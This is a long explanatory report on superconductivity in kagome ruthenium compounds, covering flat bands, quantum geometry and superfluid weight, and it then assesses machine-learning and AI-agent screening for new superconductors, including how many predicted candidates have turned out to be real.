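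The cancellation fails once electrons can hop beyond the nearest atom. Deng and colleagues used a simple model of LaRu3Si2 with a hopping term t of −0.39 electronvolts between nearest neighbours and 0.048 between second neighbours. Some atoms outside the hexagon are second neighbours of just one atom on it, so nothing cancels the hop from that atom. In this model the second-neighbour hops alone spread the flat band over about 0.29 electronvolts, close to the 0.3 from the full calculation. Real crystals also allow hops between layers and through other atoms. Winiarski and colleagues point out that the kagome network is never fully isolated from its surroundings, so its flat band always gains some slope.

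### Higher Tc or magnetism

Peotta and Törmä (2015), in *Superfluidity in topologically nontrivial flat bands*, explain the appeal of flat bands. In an ordinary wide band, BCS theory makes Tc proportional to exp(−1/Un), where U is the strength of the attraction between electrons and n is the density of states at the Fermi level. If Un is 0.2, the exponential is 0.0067. Halving the attraction reduces it to 0.000045, so Tc falls by a factor of about 150. In a band much narrower than U, Tc is proportional to U, so halving the attraction only halves Tc. Even a fairly weak attraction could then give a high Tc, and Peotta and Törmä mention room-temperature superconductivity as the eventual goal.

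Unfortunately, a flat band also favours magnetism. Electrons with the same spin tend to stay apart, so lining up the spins reduces their repulsion. In an ordinary metal this takes energy, because two electrons with the same spin cannot share a state and some must move to higher ones. In a flat band it takes none, because all the states have the same energy. Edmund Stoner proposed in 1946 that a metal becomes magnetic when the repulsion multiplied by the density of states at the Fermi level exceeds one. Aoki notes that more accurate theories make the threshold stricter. But Elliott Lieb proved in 1989 that in one class of flat-band lattices, any repulsion, however weak, produces magnetism when the flat band is half full.

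Magnetism splits a flat band by spin and shifts it away from the Fermi level, so it no longer helps pairing. Deng and colleagues report that this almost always happens in two related kagome families when a flat band lies close to the Fermi level. They describe LaRu3Si2 and its relatives as the only known kagome metals with a flat band near the Fermi level that superconduct at normal pressure and have no magnetic order. CsCr3Sb5 also has flat bands near the Fermi level, but it superconducts only at about 36,000 to 79,000 atmospheres, with a Tc of at most 6.4 K.

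### How a flat band can carry a current

Even without magnetism, a flat band might also prevent electron pairs from moving once they form. An electron's velocity depends on the slope of its band, meaning how fast its energy changes with momentum, and in a flat band that slope is zero.

The superfluid weight, D_s, measures how well the pairs carry a current. All the pairs share one quantum wave, and a supercurrent flows when the phase of this wave shifts steadily from one end of the crystal to the other. The superfluid weight describes how much energy such a shift costs. It also determines how far a magnetic field reaches into the superconductor:

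penetration depth = 1 / √(μ₀ D_s)

where μ₀ is the magnetic constant. With a superfluid weight of zero, there would be no supercurrent and no Meissner effect. A small weight can also limit Tc, because heat may scramble the shared phase at a temperature where the pairs still hold together. Hiorth, Gutierrez-Amigo and colleagues (2026), in *Ab-initio superfluid weight and superconducting penetration depth*, cite several studies suggesting that this happens in some cuprates.

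The superfluid weight is the sum of a conventional part and a geometric part. The conventional part comes from the slopes of the bands:

D_conv = (1/V) Σ [Δ² / (ε² + Δ²)^(3/2)] × (slope)²

V is the volume of the unit cell, Δ is the superconducting gap and ε is a state's energy measured from the Fermi level. The factor in square brackets has a peak at the Fermi level and is large only within about Δ of it. A smaller gap makes the peak narrower and taller, but the area under it is always 2. The conventional part therefore hardly depends on the strength of the pairing. It depends on how steep the bands are near the Fermi level, and is zero for a perfectly flat band.

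The geometric part comes from how the electron states change with momentum. In the simple kagome model, each state is a mixture of waves on the three atoms of the unit cell, and the proportions vary with momentum. The quantum metric, g, measures how fast the states change. If two states in the same band differ in momentum by a small amount q, the squared overlap of their wavefunctions is about 1 − gq². For isolated atoms, the states don't change with momentum, so g is zero and the pairs cannot move.

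The hexagon patterns on the kagome lattice give a rough idea of how pairs can move. Neighbouring hexagons share one atom, so their trapped states overlap. A single electron still cannot leave its hexagon, because the waves outside cancel. But when two electrons attract each other on the shared atom, they disturb the cancellation, and the pair can move to the next hexagon.

Peotta and Törmä showed that in an isolated flat band, the superfluid weight is proportional to both the average quantum metric and the strength of the attraction. Nikolai Kopnin had already calculated that pairs could carry a current in a flat band on the surface of layered graphene. According to *Quantum geometry in superfluidity and superconductivity* (2023), it was unclear at the time which property of the states made this possible.

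The 2015 result guaranteed a supercurrent only for bands with a nonzero Chern number, an integer that describes how the states twist over the full range of momenta. *Band geometry, Berry curvature and superfluid weight* (2016) showed that a band with a Chern number of zero can carry one too. It also extended the theory to bands that are not flat, which makes it possible to calculate the geometric part for the two borides.

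### The numbers for the two borides

The geometric part becomes important only when the superconducting gap is about as large as the width of the band, or larger. From the measured Tc, Albu Mustaf and colleagues estimate a gap of 0.106 millielectronvolts in YRu3B2 and 0.147 in LuRu3B2. The quasi-flat band in the borides, at about 0.7 electronvolts, is thousands of times wider. The team calculated the following superfluid weights, in units of 1/(henry × metre):

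| Compound and direction of current | Conventional part | Geometric part | Conventional ÷ geometric |
|---|---|---|---|
| YRu3B2, within the layers | 7.8 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ | 30,000 |
| YRu3B2, between the layers | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ | 8,000 |
| LuRu3B2, within the layers | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 6.3 × 10¹⁵ | 98,000 |
| LuRu3B2, between the layers | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 130,000 |

Quantum geometry supplies about 0.003 per cent of the superfluid weight within the layers of YRu3B2. Hiorth and colleagues did the same kind of calculation for lead and niobium and found that the conventional part was about 10,000 times larger than the geometric part. By this measure, the borides behave like ordinary metals that have no kagome lattice.

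The absolute values are less certain than the ratios. For currents within the layers, the calculated weights imply penetration depths of 32 nanometres for YRu3B2 and 36 for LuRu3B2. These are close to the 32.6 and 32 that Albu Mustaf and colleagues list as experimental, but they derived those values from an assumed number of mobile electrons, so the agreement is a weak test. Estimates based on the field at which magnetism starts to enter the samples are much larger, at 198 and 167 nanometres. The team suggests that disorder and simplifications in the theory contribute to the difference. If 198 nanometres is right, the actual superfluid weight of YRu3B2 is nearly 40 times smaller than calculated. Even if the whole reduction were in the conventional part, that part would still be almost 800 times the geometric part.

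A larger gap would not change the result much either. When the team raised the gap to 2 millielectronvolts, which would normally correspond to a Tc of about 13 K, the geometric part grew roughly a hundredfold. In YRu3B2 it would still be about one three-hundredth of the conventional part within the layers.

The table also shows that a supercurrent should flow more easily between the layers than along them. Albu Mustaf and colleagues link this difference to the "quasi-two-dimensional character" of the kagome structure, but a material made of nearly separate layers would normally show the opposite. The ruthenium layers are about 3.0 ångströms apart, hardly more than the 2.7 ångströms between neighbouring ruthenium atoms within a layer. The trapped hexagon state belongs to a single isolated layer, so it describes these crystals poorly.

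The Gdańsk group's separate calculation supports the same conclusion. Winiarski and colleagues saw "no obvious" kagome-type flat band in YRu3B2, although they describe the bands at the Fermi level as sloping relatively little. None of the three groups that made the compound has measured its bands directly.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a flat band. Deng and colleagues' screenGing criterion was a local peak in the density of states within 0.5 electronvolts of the Fermi level, which YRu3B2 met. This criterion is reasonable for sorting hundreds of compounds but very loose for explaining superconductivity. Phonons pair electrons only within at most about 0.1 electronvolts of the Fermi level, so a peak near the edge of the 0.5-electronvolt range would not raise Tc.

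### What the quasi-flat band does contribute

The press release is still partly right, because the quasi-flat band matters for pairing even though its geometry hardly affects the current. Each ruthenium atom has five d orbitals, which are electron clouds with different shapes and orientations. The d(x²−y²) orbital forms the quasi-flat band. The other main orbital at the Fermi level, d(xz), forms other bands.

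| Calculated for YRu3B2 | d(x²−y²), quasi-flat band | d(xz) |
|---|---|---|
| Density of states at the Fermi level (per electronvolt and spin) | 0.754 | 1.125 |
| Coupling to the main ruthenium vibration (rydbergs per bohr) | 0.0202 | 0.0125 |
| Superconducting gap (millielectronvolts) | about 0.8 | about 0.1 |

Albu Mustaf and colleagues estimate that d(xz) contributes only about a quarter as much to λ as d(x²−y²) does, treating the coupling of d(xz) as half as strong and the two densities of states as similar. The contribution depends on the density of states and the square of the coupling, so their exact figures give a ratio of (0.0125 / 0.0202)² × (1.125 / 0.754), or about 0.57. The quasi-flat states still contribute more, though by less than the team suggests. The calculated gaps are stronger evidence because they come from a full calculation of the coupling. Their absolute values are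 probably too high, as the predicted Tc was, but an eightfold difference between the two gaps is hard to dismiss.

In the team's simpler mean-field model, where each electron responds to the average effect of all the others, the ranking reversed and d(xz) had a slightly larger gap. The model applies the same attraction to all 32 of its orbitals, so the ranking mostly reflects how many states each orbital has at the Fermi level, and d(xz) has more. The full calculation allows the attraction to differ between orbitals, so it is the better guide here. In LaRu3Si2 the quasi-flat orbital has both the stronger coupling and about twice as many states as d(xz).

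Comparisons within the family also suggest that a flatter band helps. The quasi-flat band has less than half as many states at the Fermi level in the borides as in LaRu3Si2. This accounts for nearly half of the fall in the total density of states, which is one of two reasons the borides have a lower λ. Earlier work attributed the lower Tc of another relative, ThRu3Si2 (3.8 K), to a shift of the flat bands away from the Fermi level. But YRu3Si2 has a similar Tc of 3.4 K without the extra electron that thorium supplies, so flat bands are not the only factor. Gaggl and colleagues suggest that the lattice and the electronic structure may play different roles in different members of the family.

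A photo caption in Aalto University's release attributes the superconductivity to the kagome lattice instead of flat bands, which fits the calculations better. Almost all the states at the Fermi level come from the kagome layer's ruthenium atoms, and the vibration that contributes most to the pairing moves those same atoms.

### What this means for SuperC's idea

The two compounds don't really test the idea that quantum geometry can lead to a high Tc. The screen did not calculate quantum geometry, so neither the discovery of the compounds nor their low critical temperatures are evidence for or against the idea.

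The calculations do show how far these materials are from the conditions the idea requires. LaRu3Si2 has a much flatter band than the borides, but in Deng and colleagues' simple model of it, the geometric part supplies about 1 per cent of the superfluid weight, or 2 per cent if the Fermi level is moved to the peak in the density of states. The two parts become comparable only when the gap reaches about 100 millielectronvolts, which by the usual BCS relation would mean a Tc of around 660 K. A superconductor with a Tc of 300 K would have a gap of about 45 millielectronvolts. For geometry to matter much, its band would have to be roughly that narrow, about a seventh of the width in LaRu3Si2 and a fifteenth of that in the borides. The material would also have to avoid becoming magnetic, and narrow bands make magnetism more likely.

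Models of this kind can also greatly overestimate Tc. Deng and colleagues' model gave 33 K for LaRu3Si2, more than four times the measured value, even though they had set the attraction to match the gap from their more detailed calculation. They blame the mean-field method, which tends to overestimate Tc, and the model's focus on a single orbital.

Twisted graphene is more relevant to SuperC's idea. Two sheets of carbon can become superconducting when one is rotated by about a degree relative to the other. Aalto University says that Törmä's group and Tero Heikkilä's group in Jyväskylä showed in 2020 that quantum geometry could partly explain this.

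SuperC can now look for other examples with a method that Hiorth and colleagues developed. The method needs little beyond an ordinary DFT calculation of the bands, so it could be added to a large screen without much extra computation. That would suit the consortium's newer project, which is meant to design and test materials based on quantum geometry, according to the Kavli Foundation's *Next-Generation Superconductors*. The current version of the method assumes that electrons in all orbitals pair equally strongly, but the large difference between the two gaps calculated for the borides suggests that this will often be wrong.

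## How do machine-learning models predict superconductors, and how much time do they save?

The 1:3:2 family was small enough for Deng and colleagues to run the full coupling calculation on every compound that passed their stability filter. A search across all types of crystal has to cover hundreds of thousands of metals, far too many for the full calculation. Researchers therefore train models to estimate Tc in seconds, then run the full calculation only on the best candidates. The models differ mainly in their training data, with some learning from measured critical temperatures and others from computed couplings or whole Eliashberg functions.

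### Predicting Tc from a chemical formula

The oldest models need only a chemical formula. A program converts the formula into a list of numbers, such as the average atomic mass of the elements and how widely the masses differ. An algorithm then fits these numbers to measured values of Tc. The method requires no assumption about what pairs the electrons, so it also applies to cuprates and other unconventional superconductors, whose Tc nobody can compute.

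Valentin Stanev and colleagues published the best-known model of this kind in 2018, trained on the SuperCon database. They found several atomic properties that correlate with Tc and proposed many compounds as possible high-temperature superconductors, according to Xie and colleagues. SuperCon contains many repeated and wrong entries, so later groups put much of their effort into improving the data. Gashmard, Shakeripour and Alaei kept 13,022 compounds after cleaning the database for their 2024 paper, *Predicting superconducting transition temperature through advanced machine learning and innovative feature engineering*.

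The reported accuracy of such models can mislead. The review *Application of Machine Learning in Material Synthesis and Property Prediction* describes one that accounts for 96 per cent of the variation in Tc but has a typical error of 6.3 K. Both figures can be true because measured values run from near zero to more than 130 K, and a model can account for much of that range just by telling cuprates from ordinary metals. An error of 6.3 K is too large for the model to be useful in judging a compound like YRu3B2.

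Manium, Geisler and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-accelerated extraction of experimental superconducting parameters for physical insight and prediction*, used a language model to collect measurements from more than 47,000 preprints. Where their values overlap with SuperCon's, the median difference is only 0.25 K. They trained a model to predict Tc using 5,843 superconductors, and its median error was 1.6 K on compounds outside the training set. The training set contains no ordinary metals, though, so the model has little basis for identifying compounds that do not superconduct.

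They also left whole families of superconductors out of the training data to test whether the model could have predicted them. It failed badly for cuprates, with a squared error on a logarithmic scale about eleven times that of guessing the average cuprate Tc for every compound. The result was similar for iron-based superconductors. Such models can help chemists adjust the composition of a known superconductor, but the biggest advances in Tc came from new families, where the models are least reliable.

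### Learning from computed couplings

A surrogate model approximates a slow calculation in a small fraction of the time. To build one for superconductors, researchers run the DFPT calculation on a sample of materials and train a model to reproduce the results. The training set can include metals with a computed Tc near zero, and every example comes with a crystal structure. Many of these models are graph neural networks, which represent a crystal as a network of atoms linked to their neighbours. Surrogate models trained on DFPT results only cover conventional superconductors.

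Kamal Choudhary and Kevin Garrity built an early model of this type in 2022, after calculating couplings for 1,058 compounds. Their sample was small, and they used a very coarse grid for the vibrations. For *Sampling the Whole Materials Space for Conventional Superconducting Materials* (2023), Cerqueira, Sanna and Marques first computed a much larger training set. They took compounds from Alexandria within 50 millielectronvolts per atom of the hull and removed insulators, magnetic compounds and those with few electron states at the Fermi level. To select for stiff lattices, they used a separate network to estimate Debye temperatures and dropped compounds below 300 K. To save computing time, they mostly kept to symmetric crystals with at most eight atoms per unit cell.

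Cerqueira and colleagues obtained couplings for 6,912 compounds without unstable vibrations. About 10 per cent of these had a computed Tc above 5 K. The best model used the crystal structure, the composition, the density of states and the estimated Debye temperature to predict λ, ω_log and Tc together. They applied it to 191,528 metals and ran DFPT on those with a predicted Tc above 5 K.

| Metals searched | Number | Stable vibrations in DFPT | Computed Tc above 5 K |
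|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, up to 8 atoms, within 50 meV per atom of the hull | 108,771 | 514 | 209 (41%) |
| Symmetric, up to 5 atoms, 50–100 meV per atom above the hull | 65,288 | 721 | 549 (76%) |
| Less symmetric, up to 5 atoms, within 50 meV per atom of the hull | 17,469 | 114 | 72 (63%) |
| Total | 191,528 | 1,349 | 830 (62%) |

Cerqueira and colleagues give the overall success rate as 65 per cent, slightly more than these counts imply. Either figure is about six times the rate in the training set, so the model helps to pick out compounds with strong coupling. But the percentages leave out compounds with unstable vibrations, which also took computing time. The model was most successful with compounds further from the hull, which are harder to make.

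The training set and the search together gave 545 compounds with a computed Tc above 10 K. The most striking is LiMoN2, a layered nitride that chemists first made in 1992 but soon dismissed as a possible superconductor because its electrons move easily in all three dimensions. Its computed Tc was 46 K in one crystal structure and 22 K in another, a difference that a model given only the formula cannot predict. A more complete calculation lowered the higher value to about 38 K. The real material may have a lower Tc still, because the original samples had lithium on about 15 per cent of the molybdenum sites.

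A trained surrogate model can be reused in other searches. In *Search for thermodynamically stable ambient-pressure superconducting hydrides in the GNoME database*, researchers started with 490 cubic hydrides from GNoME, Google DeepMind's collection of predicted crystals. They used ordinary DFT to narrow these to 261 nonmagnetic metals, then estimated Tc with a surrogate model called ALIGNN.

### Learning the whole Eliashberg function

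A single Tc contains little information about the coupling behind it. Metals with coupling strengths λ of 0.1 and 0.25 both have a Tc of practically zero, so a model trained on Tc alone cannot learn how they differ. The Eliashberg function shows the difference and which vibrations are responsible. Simple sums over the predicted function give λ and ω_log, and the Allen–Dynes formula then gives Tc for any chosen μ*.

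*Recent progress in the JARVIS infrastructure for next-generation data-driven materials design* (2023) uses the Choudhary–Garrity data to compare predicting Tc directly with deriving it from a predicted Eliashberg function. Deriving Tc from the function gave an average error of 1.39 K, about 24 per cent lower than direct prediction. *ALIGNN 2.0* (2026) describes a method that predicts Tc directly, then uses the Eliashberg function to refine the result where needed.

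Gibson, Hire and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating superconductor discovery through tempered deep learning of the electron-phonon spectral function*, computed Eliashberg functions for 818 materials and divided each function into about fifty frequency steps for a network to predict. With so little data, the results depended heavily on the random numbers a network started from, so the team trained 100 networks, each on a different random resampling of the data, and combined their predictions. The average error in Tc was 2.5 K, or 2.1 K if the networks also received the phonon density of states, which counts the vibrations at each frequency.

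Much of the same group, at the University of Florida, then built BEE-NET, also an ensemble of 100 networks, and trained it on the roughly 7,000 Eliashberg functions that Cerqueira and colleagues had computed. During training, the group scored errors by the "earth mover's distance", which measures how far the predicted coupling would have to shift along the frequency axis to match the correct answer. The usual squared error penalises a peak at slightly the wrong frequency as heavily as one that is far off. Replacing it reduced the average error in Tc from 1.41 to 1.20 K for the version that uses only the crystal structure. A second version also uses the phonon density of states and has an average error of 0.87 K, but it needs a coarse phonon calculation for every compound.

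Comparing the models by these errors alone would be unfair, because an error of 1 K is more serious when most test compounds have a Tc near zero. A model that always predicted zero would have an average error equal to the mean Tc of the test set.

| Model | Average error in Tc | Mean Tc of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Choudhary and Garrity, direct prediction | 1.84 K | 2.7 K |
| Cerqueira and colleagues | 2.74 K | 8.1 K |
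| BEE-NET, structure only | 1.20 K | 2.4 K |
| BEE-NET, with phonon density of states | 0.87 K | 2.4 K |

The model of Cerqueira and colleagues has the largest error in the table, but that error is a third of the mean Tc. The structure-only version of BEE-NET has half the error that would result from predicting a Tc of zero for every compound. This comparison uses the mean Tc of the training set, which the table lists, and assumes that the test compounds are similar.

 

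Gibson and colleagues also warn that a low average error can be misleading. A straight-line fit to their data had an average error of 2.84 K, close to that of published neural networks, but its squared error was worse than that of guessing the mean Tc every time.

### Replacing DFT in the stability tests

A predicted Tc means little until the atoms are in their resting positions and the crystal has passed both stability tests. Learned interatomic potentials can do part of this work because they approximate energies and forces without a DFT run at every step. In *High-throughput study of electrical conductivity in ordered metals* (2026), researchers used a potential called Orb to find the atoms' resting positions in Alexandria's compounds, then estimated λ with an existing surrogate model.

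The BEE-NET group used the older potential M3GNet. Its structures were good enough for predicting Tc, with an average error only 0.04 K larger than for structures from DFT. Its energies were much less accurate, and the group later found that M3GNet had placed compounds about 140 millielectronvolts per atom too close to the hull. That error is larger than the usual margin for calling a compound stable. The group had to use DFT afterwards to remove the unstable compounds.

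Vibrations are harder still to predict, because they depend on tiny changes in force. *"One defect, one potential" strategy for accurate machine learning prediction* (2025) shows that a potential trained for one crystal defect can accurately predict that defect's phonons in about a minute. The computing time for the same calculation with DFT grows as the fourth power of the number of atoms. But training the potential also requires DFT calculations, and with a faster form of DFT, the training took longer than calculating the phonons directly. The time saved is therefore likely to be smaller for the small unit cells in most superconductor screens. The BEE-NET group still tested vibrations with DFT and listed replacing it with a learned model as a future improvement.

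### From 1.3 million candidates to two samples

*Developing a Complete AI-Accelerated Workflow for Superconductor Discovery* combines all these parts. It appeared as a preprint in March 2025 and in *npj Computational Materials* in 2026. Jason Gibson, Richard Hennig and their colleagues took 85,700 metals from the Alexandria and Materials Project databases. They created another 1.22 million structures by replacing elements in known metals with neighbouring elements in the periodic table.

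| Stage | New structures | Database metals |
|---|---|---|
| Starting number | 1,220,000 | 85,700 |
| Predicted to be metallic | 974,000 | already known |
| Predicted not to break up into pure elements | 822,000 | already known |
| Tc above 5 K by BEE-NET, structure only | 15,000 | 3,300 |
| Near the hull by M3GNet | 5,600 | already known |
| Near the hull by DFT | 1,300 | already known |
| Stable vibrations in a coarse DFT calculation | 680 | 1,000 |
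| Tc above 5 K by BEE-NET, with phonons | 390 | 761 |
| Tc above 5 K by full DFT coupling calculation | 204 | 537 |

The last row adds up to 741 compounds. Nearly three quarters of them came from the databases, and only about one in 6,000 of the new structures was among them. The group completed full coupling calculations for only 866 of the 1,151 compounds that reached the last stage, presumably because some calculations failed. Of the 866 calculations, 86 per cent confirmed a Tc above 5 K, although the preprint's abstract gives the final precision as 87 per cent. This precision measures agreement with DFT, not how many of the compounds would superconduct in a laboratory.

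The models' high precision also meant that they missed many superconductors. In tests, the structure-only filter kept just 51 per cent of the compounds with a computed Tc above 5 K. The group deliberately chose strict versions of its models to avoid wasting calculations, which makes sense when there are far more candidates than anyone can make. But the 741 are only some of the superconductors in the pool, probably fewer than half.

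For laboratory testing, the group looked for compounds with a fairly high predicted Tc, a low energy above the hull and a known conventional superconductor as their parent. It chose two variants of Be2Nb3 in which hafnium replaces some of the niobium.

| | Be2Hf2Nb | Be2HfNb2 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy above the hull (meV per atom) | 94 | 62 |
| Tc computed in the screen | 14.9 K | 7.5 K |
| Tc recomputed with a denser grid and μ* = 0.21 | 9.3 K | 5.1 K |
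| Measured Tc | 3.18 K | 4.24 K |

Both compounds superconduct, but the screen had overestimated their Tc by factors of 4.7 and 1.8 and ranked them in the wrong order. The recalculation came closer, partly because the group had chosen a μ* well above the usual range to match the measured Tc of Be2Nb3.

The group also didn't make quite the crystal it had predicted. Each unit cell of Be2Nb3 has two niobium atoms on one kind of site and four on another. In the predicted Be2Hf2Nb, hafnium fills the four-atom site. In the sample, according to the X-ray data, hafnium filled the two-atom site and half of the four-atom site, with niobium in the other half. Such compositional disorder is likely because hafnium and niobium are similar in size. The group calculated Tc for several disordered arrangements and found that all the stable ones should superconduct, with a Tc of 4.2 K or above. That is closer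 to the measured 3.18 K but still too high.

The preprint shows both transitions as drops in resistance, which are the weakest of the usual evidence that a whole sample superconducts. Be2HfNb2 also had a small drop near 9 K, which the group attributes to a few per cent of leftover niobium. That impurity can't explain the main transition at 4.24 K, but magnetisation or heat-capacity data would make the case that the whole sample superconducts much stronger.

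### How much time does this save?

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Screening phonon-mediated superconductors from static orbital Hamiltonians*, timed the full DFPT calculation for seven well-studied materials on 96 processors. It took between 0.9 hours for BaBiO3 and 26.5 hours for LaH10, or roughly 90 to 2,500 processor-hours. Niobium was in the middle, with 7.5 hours or 720 processor-hours. The BEE-NET group puts its learned filters at "seconds" per material. Assuming ten seconds on one processor, a search of 200,000 materials compares as follows:

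| | One material | 200,000 materials |
|---|---|---|
| Full DFPT calculation | 720 processor-hours | 144 million processor-hours |
| Learned model | 10 seconds | 556 processor-hours |

A computer with 10,000 processors would need about 600 days for the full calculations and a little over three minutes for the predictions, which makes the predictions about 260,000 times faster. Depending on which of the seven timings is used, that figure would range from about 30,000 to 900,000.

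The saving for a whole project is much smaller, because researchers still have to compute the training data and check the predictions. Cerqueira and colleagues completed about 8,260 coupling calculations to search 191,528 metals. If each calculation took 720 processor-hours, they used about 6 million processor-hours, roughly one twenty-third of the 138 million needed to run the calculation for every metal.

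Machine learning saves more time when other groups reuse the training data. The BEE-NET group needed no new coupling calculations for training and completed only 866 to search 1.3 million candidates, though it also ran coarse phonon calculations on several thousand. Comparing this with running DFPT on every candidate overstates the time machine learning saves, because researchers would first use ordinary DFT to remove insulators and unstable crystals, as in the 1:3:2 screen.

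None of this speeds up laboratory work. The BEE-NET group made two of its 741 compounds, and notes that such screens produce far more candidates than experimenters can test. Both compounds were hard to make because beryllium evaporates at the temperatures needed to melt the mixture. The chemists started with at least five times too much beryllium and remelted each sample until the excess had boiled away, aiming for about 40 milligrams, to within a few milligrams.

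Cerqueira and colleagues mention a large four-year project in Japan that tested materials by more traditional means and found about 100 new superconductors. At that rate of 25 a year, confirming all 741 compounds would take about 30 years, even if they all superconducted. Most of the materials tested in the Japanese project did not superconduct, so researchers could have found more with a better list of candidates. Machine learning is more likely to speed up discovery by sparing chemists failed attempts than by shortening the calculations.

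### Few examples and flawed labels

Good superconductors are rare, so training sets contain few of them. Only 214 of the 6,912 compounds in the Cerqueira training set had a computed Tc above 10 K. From the distribution, Cerqueira and colleagues estimate that about 0.4 per cent of stable, nonmagnetic metals would exceed 20 K. The BEE-NET group's 741 compounds have a mean Tc of 11 K, against 2.4 K in its training set. The group takes this as a sign that the workflow reached beyond its training data, but the workflow removed everything below 5 K, which would have raised the mean anyway. The group acknowledges that its model probably won't work for hydrides with a high Tc, because it was trained only on materials at normal pressure and covers vibrations only up to 100 millielectronvolts.

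When data is limited, training a model on related properties as well can help. *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery* (2026) describes a model that predicts λ and ω_log alongside band gaps and conductivities, which have many more examples.

Errors in the training data are harder to fix, because even a model that imitated the data perfectly would repeat them. BEE-NET was trained on couplings that Cerqueira and colleagues computed with the same grid density that Deng and colleagues later used for the 1:3:2 family. At that density, the calculation gives a critical temperature of 6.8 K for YRu3B2, more than eight times the measured value.

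Finer grids don't remove all the errors either. The more accurate calculations of Cerqueira and colleagues give niobium a Tc of 17.0 K, compared with a measured 9.2 K, and magnesium diboride 18.9 K, compared with a measured 39 K. They give palladium hydride 37 K, while a calculation that properly treats its large hydrogen vibrations gives about 5 K. The published errors of surrogate models don't include these discrepancies, because they measure only the difference from the DFT result.

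The better version of BEE-NET has an average error of 0.87 K in Tc, which is about as large as the Tc of YRu3B2 or LuRu3B2. Its average error in λ is 0.072. For YRu3B2, an error of that size in either direction from the recalculated λ of 0.477 would put the predicted Tc at 0.85 or 3.2 K. Errors may be smaller than average for weakly coupled metals, but a model like this can't reliably distinguish a superconductor at 1 K from one at 3 K. It is much better suited to finding compounds with a Tc above 5 K, which is how the Florida group used it.

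### Screening for strong bonds

Some researchers avoid the shortage of training data by searching for a feature that should lead to a high Tc, instead of having a model predict Tc itself. In magnesium diboride, that feature is partly empty σ bonds. A σ bond holds its electrons directly between two atoms, so stretching the bond changes the electrons' energy a great deal. In most materials these bonds are full, and their electrons lie too far below the Fermi level to take part in pairing. Because some of the σ states in magnesium diboride are empty, it has electrons right at the Fermi level that couple strongly to the atoms' vibrations.

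In *AI-accelerated metallized σ-bonding screening for superconductor discovery*, Tang, Dong and colleagues (2026) turned this into a score for how much σ-bonding character the electron states at the Fermi level have. Magnesium diboride scores 10.6. In an existing database of computed critical temperatures, 418 of the 570 materials with a score above 10 had a Tc above 10 K. The team used a neural network to predict the electronic structure, then calculated the score from that prediction. Such a network can be trained on ordinary DFT calculations, which are far more plentiful than coupling calculations.

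Tang and colleagues screened 2 million structures, ran DFPT on those with a score above 10, and found 31 candidates with a computed Tc between 10 and 140 K. They studied one, B13Se, in more detail and predicted a Tc of 41 K. Its score of 67.2 is more than six times magnesium diboride's, but its predicted Tc is only slightly higher than the 39 K measured for that compound. The score is therefore useful for sorting materials but predicts their exact Tc poorly. It would also miss superconductors such as YRu3B2, whose pairing depends mainly on ruthenium's d electrons.

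Zhang and colleagues searched more broadly, using a quick physical estimate instead of a trained Tc model. They calculated from the electronic structure roughly how strongly each atom's movement would disturb the electrons, which took between half a minute and an hour on the same 96 processors. Starting from 8,833 nonmagnetic metals, they selected 260 for DFPT and found 34 with stable vibrations and a measured or computed Tc above 10 K, a few of them only under pressure. Nine were known superconductors, including magnesium diboride. Another 15 have been synthesized before, so laboratories could probably test some of them fairly quickly.

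The 34 compounds fall into two groups. Some have strong bonds but only a moderate number of electron states at the Fermi level, and others have many states but weaker coupling per state. No stable compound in the search had both strong bonds and many states. Zhang and colleagues think that a crystal with both would distort to lower its energy, losing many of those states.

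## How often do AI-proposed superconductors turn out to be real?

A predicted superconductor counts as confirmed only if its elements form a single compound, the compound has the crystal structure assumed in the calculation, and it superconducts at roughly the predicted Tc. News stories usually report only whether the material superconducts, although a Tc calculated for one crystal structure has little bearing on a sample with another. YRu3B2 and LuRu3B2 formed with the assumed structure and superconducted, but not near the predicted Tc. Larger projects have had more trouble obtaining the assumed structure.

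### ElementsClaw and its 68,000 candidates

ElementsClaw is an AI agent, a language model that plans a task and calls other programs to carry it out. Researchers at Renmin University of China, Alibaba's DAMO Academy and the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented it in *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery* (April 2026). Most of the programs it calls are versions of a single neural network trained on 125 million arrangements of atoms. One version estimates Tc, another separates superconductors from other materials, a third estimates stability and a fourth generates crystal structures.

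The team ran the first two versions on 2.4 million crystals, which took 28 hours of graphics-processor time and produced 68,000 candidates. *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性* ("Researchers predict superconductors with AI; four have been made and superconduct"; 赵, 2026) compares this figure with the roughly 2,000 materials in SuperCon. The comparison is misleading because the candidates are only predictions and the 2,000 covers just SuperCon's ordered crystals.

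An earlier stage of the project gives a better idea of how many candidates are real. The team estimated Tc for about 72,000 crystals from existing databases, then searched the literature on the 1,524 with estimates above 4 K, using the language model GPT-5 and checking the results by hand. They found a clear answer for 543 compounds, of which 158 (29 per cent) superconduct. The share was 16 per cent among compounds with the lowest predictions and 72 per cent among those predicted to exceed 15 K. The true share may be somewhat higher, because a superconductor can be mistaken for a failure if nobody has cooled it far enough, as happened with YRu3B2 in 1980.

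The 68,000 candidates also had to pass the second version of the network, which the team had trained on those 543 compounds. This extra filter probably raised the success rate, but 543 examples is a small training set for sorting 2.4 million crystals.

The laboratory tests covered a much narrower range. The literature search had not settled whether 981 compounds were superconductors. The team grouped these by composition, removed the toxic, radioactive and unstable ones, and found a promising cluster of metals containing zirconium and rhenium. It then focused on two combinations of elements, hafnium–zirconium–rhenium and zirconium–vanadium–rhenium.

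| Compound | Why the team made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hf21Re25 | Known compound, missing from databases of superconductors | Superconducts at 2.5 K |
| HfZrRe4 | Generated by the network | Superconducts at 5.9 K |
| HfZr3Re8 and Hf3ZrRe8 | Generated in the same search | Superconduct at 5.9 K and 5.7 K |
| Zr4VRe7 | GNoME entry for which the team predicted a different structure | Superconducts at 3.5 K |
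| Zr2VRe3 | High predicted Tc | Formed, but does not superconduct |
| Zr3ScRe8 | Resembles the compounds that had worked | Superconducts at 6.5 K |
| HfZrRe | Control, predicted to be unstable | Separated into several phases |

The network generated compounds by proposing structures for combinations of hafnium, zirconium and rhenium that add up to 12 atoms. The team kept those that were within 50 millielectronvolts per atom of the hull and had a predicted Tc above 4 K.

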